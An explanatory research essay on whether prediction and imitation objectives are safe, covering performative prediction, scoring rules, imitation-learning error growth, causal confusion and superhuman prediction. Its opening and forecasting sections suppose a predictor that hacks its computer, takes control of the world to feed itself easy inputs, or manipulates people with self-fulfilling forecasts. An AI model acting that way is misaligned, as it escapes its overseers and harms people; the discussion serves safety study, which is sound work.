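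Finnveden then imagined a string of text that would drive GPT-3's researchers mad and make them hand the model control of the world. If optimal performance means the lowest total loss over all of history, the best model may well print the string, take over and give itself easy questions forever. If it means predicting each requested word correctly, printing the string is just a wrong prediction. He thinks ordinary supervised training selects for the second kind of performance, because it pushes the model away from a wrong label each time, even if that label is always followed by ten easy questions.

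Shah tentatively agreed for plain gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its loss. But developers also compare training runs and keep the settings that did best. He thought this could favour models that cause themselves to be asked easy questions. He also thought the safety came only from the model being short-sighted, and doubted that such a system could do enough to be worth building.

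Another commenter argued that "prediction" is not a well-defined objective. Specifying log loss isn't enough, because calculating expected loss on unseen data requires a prior over that data, and for some priors the resulting objective won't be outer aligned. One could instead judge the model against what really happens. The model then looks harmless at its optimum, but anything that could go wrong counts as a failure to predict the future well enough, including a failure to foresee that the model would turn on its users. On this view, Finnveden's title is technically true but leaves the whole problem in inner alignment. That seems right, and Finnveden said himself that he was mostly trying to clarify terminology.

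Another objection, from a reader of Hubinger's original definition, is that for any model with perfect loss, there is another that first hacks its operating system and then gives exactly the same outputs. Log loss depends only on the outputs, so both models score perfectly. Since the definition requires *every* perfect model to be aligned, no loss that depends only on outputs can satisfy it. Hubinger replied that he counts all of a model's channels to the world as part of its output. In his exchange with Finnveden, Shah pointed out that if every channel is included, the lowest loss may go to a system that takes control of the world and feeds itself inputs it can predict. Finnveden would rather ignore side channels when judging a loss and guard against them separately. This is a sensible way to compare losses, but the test then covers only what the model writes, not what it does to the computer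 it runs on.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. If enough depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Machine-learning researchers study the wider phenomenon as performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the data in response to deploying a predictive model.

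Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) applied this worry about self-fulfilling prophecies to machines built only to predict. Such a machine could manipulate people without being designed to. One possibility raised in discussion is that people believe the machine's gloomy forecasts and so make them come true. The machine then learns, accurately, that its gloomy forecasts come true, and makes another. Finnveden treats this as the main case where prediction may fail his test. If people act on a model's forecasts, the forecasts with the lowest loss may be those that lead people to make the world more predictable, and a world where everyone is dead is very predictable.

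Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that is small enough to calculate. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability $p$ that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the true probability becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A forecast $p$ is self-confirming when $f(p)=p$, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table also lists the log loss for these forecasts and two others.

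| Published probability of a run | True probability after readers react | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest and have exactly the same loss, although one probably leaves the bank standing and the other probably ruins it. The best score goes to neither. A forecaster that chose its forecast purely for the score would publish about 97%, which exaggerates the danger and makes a run very likely. (The bad side wins only because of the shape of this curve, and a mirror-image curve would favour the calm forecast.)

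The exaggeration is not peculiar to this bank. At a self-confirming forecast, the slope of the expected log loss is

$$-f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is zero only if $p$ is one half or a small change in the forecast has no effect on readers. Otherwise the forecaster can lower its loss by moving away from the truth. Oesterheld and Treutlein's group prove a general version for smooth scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence. Under mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast almost never confirms itself, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and a quadratic scoring rule, and the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

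Better scoring rules help only a little. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that the usual rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class that avoids it in a model with yes-or-no forecasts and audits. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like, if they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the world. But their rule makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. They also prove that no rule can do the same for three or more outcomes, and a next-token predictor has thousands of possible outcomes.

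When a forecast can change the outcome, it may be easier to ask what would happen under each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a stylised Covid example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it there are always many. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because one above one half triggers distancing and any other leaves the cases to occur. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and neither statement becomes false when someone reads it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a predictor can still influence which action people take by misreporting some of the conditional forecasts, and proposes making predictors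 compete in a zero-sum game to prevent this.

One could also ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) attributes this suggestion partly to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who want a system that understands the world without preferring any outcome, as they describe in *The Scientist AI*. The objection is that the person asking does read the answer, so the forecast describes a world they are not in. But forecasts that account for being read usually have several consistent solutions, and "choosing among them is an act", which in the newspaper example may decide whether the bank survives.

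### Why old text helps

Much of this incentive disappears when a model trains on stored text. People wrote the words before the model predicted them, so no prediction can change what comes next. In the notation of the bank example, $f$ is constant and $f'(p)=0$, so the loss is lowest at the truth.

The same protection still partly applies when outcomes respond to forecasts, provided that each round of training treats the latest outcomes as fixed. Oesterheld, Treutlein and their colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this training leads to self-confirming forecasts but doesn't select among them by score. In the newspaper example, retraining that begins with a forecast below 60% ends at 10%, and retraining that begins above 60% ends at 90%. Either final forecast is accurate, but the bank's fate depends on where training started. Language models may be going through a slow version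 of this process, because each new model trains partly on text by people who have read earlier models' output.

Stored text also can't show how a model will behave once its predictions affect outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that a model trained only on historical data might start to exploit its influence once it detects that it has some. The model might also search over possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Training on old text would not penalise that search, because the honest prediction scores best when the outcome is already fixed.

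## What does the objective reward when the copy is imperfect?

No trained model matches the human distribution exactly. If a system can't do everything people do, training selects the behaviour with the lowest loss among those the system can produce, and that may be behaviour nobody wants.

### The robot that always fails

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks by demonstration. She succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also let the pile collapse in almost exactly the way she does.

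Let $f$ be the probability that the robot fails and $s$ the probability that it stacks slowly. To keep the loss finite, suppose the robot gives fast stacking a tiny fixed probability $\delta$, which it cannot raise. Then $f+s=1-\delta$, and the expected loss is

$$-0.95\ln\delta \;-\; 0.05\ln f.$$

The first term is fixed. Slow stacking has no term in the loss because the person never does it, so any probability the robot gives it only reduces $f$ and raises the loss. The minimum is at $s=0$, where the robot puts as much probability as it can on failure. With $\delta=0.001$, the losses are as follows.

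| Chance that the robot stacks slowly | Chance that it fails | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 6.56 |
| 49.9% | 50% | 6.60 |
| 94.9% | 5% | 6.71 |
| 99.8% | 0.1% | 6.91 |

The most useful robot has the worst score. Christiano says that always failing also maximises the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, and makes them hardest to tell apart. Whether it makes them hardest to tell apart depends on the test. A judge who sees one attempt and guesses who made it will be right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, so that test doesn't reward slow stacking either.

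Christiano had thought the main advantage of a copy was that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes. He concludes that an imperfect copy doesn't guarantee this, and that people shouldn't want it to, because the best thing this robot can do is something the person never does. The failing robot does literally meet the guarantee, since the person sometimes drops the blocks. But a copy of a surgeon that reproduced only the surgeon's mistakes would also meet it, so meeting it doesn't make a copy safe.

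A language model can be in the robot's position. Suppose the model can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the steps, but people always work out the product elsewhere and write it straight after the question. The steps never appear in the text, so the objective doesn't reward writing them. The model does best by spreading its probability over numbers of about the right size, and a sample from it will usually be a wrong answer, written as if by someone who had done the calculation.

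In the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that he did not see why an approximation of ideal sequence prediction would fail to do what people want. He accepted that an imitator with too few examples or a poor approximation could fail as the robot does, but said it would still learn whatever human abilities it could. He thought the complaint that it should simply solve the task was "just a wish for safe AGI". He said a more capable alternative would be better than imitation if somebody could show that it was safe.

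This is a fair defence of imitation as a fallback, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example. The robot has learned everything it can from the person, including how to fail. More recordings won't help, because the robot lacks the skill to stack quickly and the loss doesn't reward it for using the skill it has.

Christiano's fallback is to maximise either a goal inferred from what the person does or a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce what she meant to do. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) stresses that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward without matching the demonstrator's distribution. A reward for a standing pile would accept a ten-second stack. It would also bring back the problem of writing the reward, which is part of why developers often combine reward with imitation by penalising a rewarded model for its KL divergence from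 the model it started as.

### Meeting the robot halfway

The person could also change her demonstration. If she deliberately takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, a robot that matches her will stack them slowly too.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game. Hugh, a human, must always complete the task but tries to look like Arthur, an AI. Arthur tries to look like Hugh. Eva, another AI, guesses which of them produced each attempt. Christiano assumes that Eva can recognise success, so if Eva can no longer tell them apart and Hugh is still succeeding, Arthur is succeeding too. The appeal for safety is that only Hugh chooses actions for their results in the world, while the two AIs just play a guessing game.

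The method can teach only what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which may be much weaker than either player. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection can't move at all. Hugh also needs to know which of his actions reveal that he is human. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy her will then chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Once the human player learns of Eva's rule, he can stop collecting stars.

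Cohen thought this combined the disadvantages of both approaches, or at least did no better than imitation. He is right that if a system can copy Hugh perfectly, this approach can't do better than plain imitation. But the block robot can't copy him perfectly, and this approach lets it build a pile where plain imitation would leave it with none. Christiano adds that researchers already do something like this informally when they demonstrate tasks that current systems can manage.

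### One slip leads to another

The block example treats each attempt as a single choice, but most imitators act many times in a row, and each action affects what they see next. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that a behavioural clone's errors can then grow with the square of the task's length.

Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the copy chooses differently from the person, averaged over situations the person gets into. Suppose the task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Then

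$$\text{cost of the copy} \;\le\; \text{cost of the person} + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the copy can make a mistake at any of $T$ steps. The other arises because a mistake may put the copy in a situation the person never encountered, where it has no examples to follow and can go wrong on every remaining step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really do show this growth. They quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in one of them,

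$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

For example, a robot might copy someone who marches left, right, left, right by looking at its own last step and taking the opposite one, but get this wrong once in a thousand steps. After a slip, every step is the opposite of the person's until the robot slips again.

| Steps | Expected mistakes if someone corrects each slip at once | Expected mistakes alone | The bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
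|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the robot's mistakes by nearly 90. The growth slows after that only because the robot can't do worse than being out of step about half the time. (Chaining many copies together also adds steps.)

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It starts with ordinary cloning. The copy then runs, and the person records what they would have done in each situation it reached. The program adds these answers to the old recordings, trains a new copy on all of them, and repeats the process. Early on, the person may take over some of the time, so that a poor copy doesn't spend the whole session in situations a better one would avoid. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting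 recognition.

With this training, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures errors in situations the copy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person acts from then on. If the copy drifts towards the kerb, the person can steer back, so $u$ is small. If it drives off a cliff, the person's skill no longer helps, so $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. The training also requires letting a half-trained copy drive.

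### When log loss is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without asking the person anything more. The reason is easiest to see for someone who always does the same thing in the same situation. As with text, the log loss on a whole recording is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy would take every action in it. If the average loss on a whole recording is $L$, then by Jensen's inequality the copy stays on the person's course throughout with probability at least $e^{-L}$. It therefore leaves the course with probability at most $L$, however many steps there are. Leaving adds at most $T$ to the total penalty, so the expected extra penalty is at most $TL$.

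This helps only if $L$ doesn't grow with $T$. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, it doesn't when the model uses the same parameters at every step, so that each step of a recording helps train the model's behavior at all the others. The set of policies the model can learn must also include the person's, a condition called realizability. If the person's choices are partly random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case.

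The block robot violates realizability, since it cannot learn to stack fast. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies next-token prediction and imitation without assuming realizability. It finds that the gap between the trained model and the best one available can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, and that efficient methods are unlikely to do much better in the worst case. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that might be able to finish a backflip from halfway through but not to get halfway. Practising from the expert's positions would then teach it only the second half.

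The result for log loss also depends on the actions being discrete, like words or chess moves, so that a copy can choose exactly the same action as a person. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, the copy will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away.

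The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert who keeps it steady. Each expert's behaviour would destabilise the other system, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation of a similar system, doing nothing and acting at random both began badly but ended with smaller errors than every trained imitator.

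Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning avoids this failure if the recordings cover a sufficiently wide range of situations. In their simulations, cloning also worked better when the model committed to four or eight actions at a time, or when it was a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise. Robot builders already use both techniques. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

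### The brake light

A copy can score very well on recordings of a person and still depend on the wrong features of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same pictures with the dashboard covered. Both achieve a low training loss, but on the road the network that saw the dashboard brakes only when the light is already on, while the other drives well.

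Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the driver brakes for two seconds. The light is on in 59 of the 60 pictures and off only in the one where she begins to brake. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on therefore has a very small $\epsilon$ on her recordings. When it drives alone, nothing turns the light on, so it never brakes.

de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in standard test problems by adding the previous action to what the network could see. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra information predicted unseen recordings better and played worse. They also cite earlier results by Wang and others on driving in a realistic video game. A model that could see the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that couldn't, but drove a little over half as far and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

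A good driver brakes in response to the road, and braking turns on the brake light. De Haan and colleagues therefore want the copy to learn $p(A\mid do(X))$, the probability of the driver's action $A$ when the observation $X$ is set by intervention, but recordings give only $p(A\mid X)$. If someone switched on the light by hand, she wouldn't brake, which would show that the light doesn't cause her braking.

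Their remedy trains one network to drive using many different subsets of its inputs. It then finds the right subset either by asking the expert about situations where the resulting policies disagree most, or by letting the policies act and comparing their scores. In their experiments, asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where the misleading clue is the person's previous action, and its method needs no further contact with the environment. *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people were looking to guide the network towards the parts of the picture that mattered. The paper still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

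### Taking a guess for a clue

Sometimes the person has information that the copy can't observe. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that cloning then generally targets a different policy from the one that describes how the expert would respond to an intervention, and that the two match only under strong conditions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe another problem that arises when a model treats its own actions as though the expert had chosen them.

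In their example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog. In the recordings, somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and she opens that box. The model sees only which box she opens and what she finds. It correctly learns that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

When the model has to choose, it samples a box, say box 1, from its prediction of what she would do. It then predicts the contents given that box 1 was opened. Because the opened box always held a prize in the recordings, the model gives the prize a probability of 1, when the true probability is one half. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had sampled that instead.

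Ortega and colleagues trace the mistake to a single factor. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what happened next. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$
$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ treats the action as evidence about what the actor knew, which is correct when the expert chose the action but not when the model did. The second formula omits this factor, so the model can learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

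The error can build up. Suppose a patient has one of two equally common illnesses, and a doctor who has seen the scan writes notes that each name the right one 90% of the time. A model without the scan has to guess when it writes the first note. If it then treats that note as the doctor's, it gives the illness named there a probability of 90%. If its second note names the same illness, the probability rises to about 99%, although the model has received no new information about the patient.

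More accurate training on the recordings would not remove this problem. The 99% is correct as a prediction of what doctors write, because two agreeing notes by a real doctor would be strong evidence. If the model were also inventing the patient, the story would be consistent. The problem arises when the patient is real, and it disappears if the model can see the scan or if the rest of its input reveals as much. Ortega's group also show that training can teach a network to treat its actions as interventions, using error signals based on what the expert would have done at that point.

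### Asking when the candidates disagree

DAgger assumes that the copy can practise and start again after a disaster. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, try to avoid the need for restarts. Their imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that may change in any way, and hands decisions back to the person when it is unsure. Like Cohen's household scheme, it starts from a list of candidate policies with prior probabilities, but it uses a different rule for when to hand back a decision.

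At each step, the imitator does the following.

1. It updates the candidates' probabilities, using only the actions that the person chose. Its own actions don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the candidates and keeps the leading ones. A candidate stays if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer sets.
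3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the person to act instead.

Suppose an imitator has two leading candidate models of a clerk who approves or refuses refunds. She approves 70% of the time according to one model and 40% according to the other. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it approves with probability 0.4 and refuses with probability 0.3. It asks the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.3, which would be zero if the models agreed exactly.

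Taking the minimum makes the method cautious. As long as the person's true policy $\pi$ is among the leaders, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than she would. Including the times it asks and she acts, the total probability of an action $a$ is at most $(1+\theta)\,\pi(a)$, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking, so an action she would never take has probability zero.

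Let $w$ be the prior probability of the person's true policy and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions. Write $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\;\le\; S,\qquad S=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

so the imitator asks less and less often. The true policy stays among the leaders for ever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. Their main theorem concerns any bad event that has probability $b$ over the first $t$ steps if the person acts throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy remains among the leaders is at most

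$$\frac{t^2S}{\Big(\ln\dfrac{t^2S}{27\,b}-3\ln\ln\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3\,b^{1/3}}\Big)\Big)^{3}}.$$

This goes to zero as $b$ does. So events that are unlikely enough when the person acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing about her and can never restart. The theorem applies no matter how bad the event is.

### What the guarantee costs

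The guarantee is numerically very weak. With two possible actions, a prior of 0.01 on the true policy, and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, $S$ is about $5\times10^{15}$. Over a thousand steps, the bound is informative only for events whose probability would be below roughly $e^{-17{,}000{,}000}$ if the person were acting. There is also up to a 1% chance that the true policy drops out of the leading set, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces that chance, but $S$ grows with the cube of $1/\alpha$.

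A similar bound implies that the expected number of questions in $t$ steps is at most $S^{1/3}t^{2/3}$, which in this example exceeds $t$ until $t$ reaches about five thousand trillion. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the prior disappointing, and don't know whether a better proof would remove it. They suggest letting the person act alone at first, which usually raises the probability of the true policy quickly.

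The paper's small simulation did far better than the theorem requires. An employee of a travel agency picks restaurant features for three clients, who leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator chooses among about half a million candidate policies, each a combination of three numbers. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. This shows that the method can work when the candidates are simple and include the true policy, but a real person's policy is not on such a list.

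The theorems also assume that the world responds the same way whether the person or the imitator acted. The assumption that the list of candidates contains the true policy is much harder to satisfy, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that it is often unrealistic. If the true policy isn't on the list, the imitator can fail without asking for help. Suppose every candidate on the block robot's list gives fast stacking the same tiny probability. When the person stacks quickly, all the candidates do equally badly, so their ranking doesn't change. When she fails, the candidates that predicted failure most strongly move up. Eventually the leading candidates all predict failure, and because they agree, the robot stops asking for help and lets the blocks fall.

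In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study the same problem under different assumptions. Their agent seeks reward, but some of its mistakes are permanent. They point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. When the agent's situation is unlike any it has met, it asks a mentor what to do. Otherwise, it relies on what it learned in similar situations. The researchers prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero over time.

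Plaut and colleagues need a measure of how similar two situations are, rather than a list of policies that includes the mentor's. They assume that what is right in one situation is nearly right in a similar one. Learning is slow if situations differ in many ways. With $n$ dimensions, the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so with ten dimensions, halving the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps. The measure also has to reflect the differences that matter. Two pictures of a street may be almost identical by most simple measures even though a child is stepping off the kerb in one of them.

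## Is a model that predicts people limited to human ability?

Base models learn almost entirely from text that people wrote, but their ability may not be limited to that of the writers. The skill needed to predict what people write may differ from the skill shown in text sampled from those predictions.

Suppose a model predicts a weak chess player's moves as well as anything could. To foresee her blunders, it probably has to notice what she overlooks, so it may understand the position better than she does. A move sampled from its predictions will still be as weak as hers. The same holds for text. Let $s(x)$ be any score for the quality of a text $x$. At the minimum of the log loss $q=p$, so

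$$\sum_x q(x)\,s(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,s(x),$$

and the model's average text is exactly as good as the average human text.

### Factoring a number to predict a list

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can require more ability than even the cleverest human writer has. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The list's author only had to pick the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes. Factoring a large number is far harder than multiplying two smaller ones.

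Suppose an author picks two ten-digit primes and writes their product, followed by the primes themselves. There are about 400 million ten-digit primes. A model that can't factor the product has to spread its probability over most of them, so its loss on the first prime is nearly 20 nats. A model that can factor the product has a loss of at most 0.7 nats, because it only has to guess which of the two primes comes first.

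A model's ability to factor numbers shows when somebody else supplies the product. Given a few lines from a list of products and their factors, followed by a new product, a perfect predictor would continue with the factors, even if no person could find them. Nobody would notice this ability if the model wrote the whole list itself, because a person can write the same kind of list by choosing the factors first and multiplying them. If the same number appeared in a forum question, the best prediction might be a reply saying that nobody knows the factors. So the average sample is no better than human text over the prompts that people naturally write, but a user can choose prompts where finding the right continuation takes more than human skill.

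Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. To predict a paper's results section from its methods, a model has to predict how the experiment turned out. To predict a news story, it may have to predict events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. People also spend hours on writing that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even human mistakes make the task harder, because the model has to predict which mistake someone will make. He compares such a model to an actress who knows a man well enough to play him with all his errors, but isn't as error-prone as he is.

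### How much does a hard task prove?

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. One critic agreed that learning to predict text need not stop at human level, but thought the comparison was confused, because human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing this perfectly would be just as hard. For example, a friend of the critic had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the outcomes of an enormous number of particle collisions.

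The critic argues that brains and models both have limited resources and use them where they reduce error most. A model would waste resources trying to predict someone's random slips, because there is almost no pattern to learn. Systematic mistakes are worth predicting, but the most efficient way to predict them is often to go through the same faulty reasoning as the person, and a model that did this would be thinking somewhat like a human.

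Another commenter made the point with a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by choosing moves at random, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show that a program trained on the game is capable.

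A defender later read Yudkowsky as claiming only that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. The claim is correct, and his critics agree with it, but it is also true of almost any task, including calculating digits of pi. It answers the common argument that a model must stop at human level because humans wrote its data, but it doesn't show how far a real model will get.

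The same commenter suggested testing where a model's useful ability comes from by comparing two ways of using a predictor to forecast a news story. The first is to ask directly for the outcome. The second is to have the model predict what a person would write while thinking through the question step by step, and then use that person's conclusion. If the second works better, much of the model's useful thinking comes from copying steps that humans take. The commenter expected the second method to be more useful for most economically valuable work, at least until models became far stronger. A model used this way could still know more than any person, but it would reason by human methods.

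### People against models at guessing the next token

In 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read random web text and guess each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters, small for the time, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

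Language models are trained to minimize log loss, which scores the whole probability distribution over next tokens, not just the likeliest guess. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers devised a second game. In it, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. From the answers, the researchers estimated that people would have had a higher loss on the full task than the small GPT-2.

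This second result is less reliable, because people's scores depended on how well they stated probabilities as well as how well they predicted. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. In the first game, the gap narrowed considerably when only whole-word tokens were counted, so unfamiliarity with tokens may have held people back. But base models have become much better predictors since the study, so the gap has almost certainly grown.

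People could still write more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A predictor also has to use every clue about the next token, including clues that don't affect the text's quality. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have outpredicted people partly by storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner. So a model can be superhuman at next-token prediction and still write worse text than a person.

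### How a copy can beat its teachers

A copy can sometimes do better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, first prove a case where this is impossible. Suppose that $k$ teachers supply the data, that each is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the model learns their combined distribution perfectly. Write $R(f_i)$ for the average score of teacher $i$. If the model samples from its predictions, it scores

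$$R(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i),$$

which is the average of its teachers and therefore never better than the best of them.

The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to answer each question, but real writers choose their subjects. Suppose a plumber gets 90% of plumbing questions right and 50% of electrical ones, and an electrician does the reverse. Each gets 70% on a test with equal numbers of both. If each had answered half of each kind of question in the data, a model that copied them perfectly would also get 70%. But if they write only about their own trades, the model gets 90% on both kinds of question, and so scores higher on the test than either of them. Zhang and colleagues leave this weighting to future work, but it probably explains much of why language models are useful, since no single person knows as many subjects.

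The method they do study is lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the sampler favours likely options. The sampler usually raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\tau=1$ it samples from the model's own predictions. Near zero it almost always picks the most likely option. Suppose that 50% of players find the best move in some position, while 20%, 15% and 15% make three different mistakes. A model that copies these players plays the best move 50% of the time at temperature 1, 75% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.25.

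This works like a vote. If people make mistakes independently, their mistakes scatter while their correct answers agree. The table gives the chance that a majority is right on a yes-or-no question.

| Number of people voting | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A model with enough data approximates a vote among a very large number of people. It will almost always be right on questions that most people tend to get right and wrong on those that most tend to get wrong.

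### Chess players rated below the copy

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained separate models on human games from the website Lichess, using players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and trained only on the moves and result of each game, written as text. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

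At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The first was therefore almost 500 points stronger than the best players in its data. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform the best players in its data.

The gain came mostly from a few positions. Moves at the low temperature raised the chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it, by only about 2 percentage points on average, but in some positions by more than 5. This is what one would expect if weak players move sensibly most of the time and lose through occasional blunders, which a vote would remove. (Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so no vote among players who faced them is literally possible. The model has to generalise from similar positions.)

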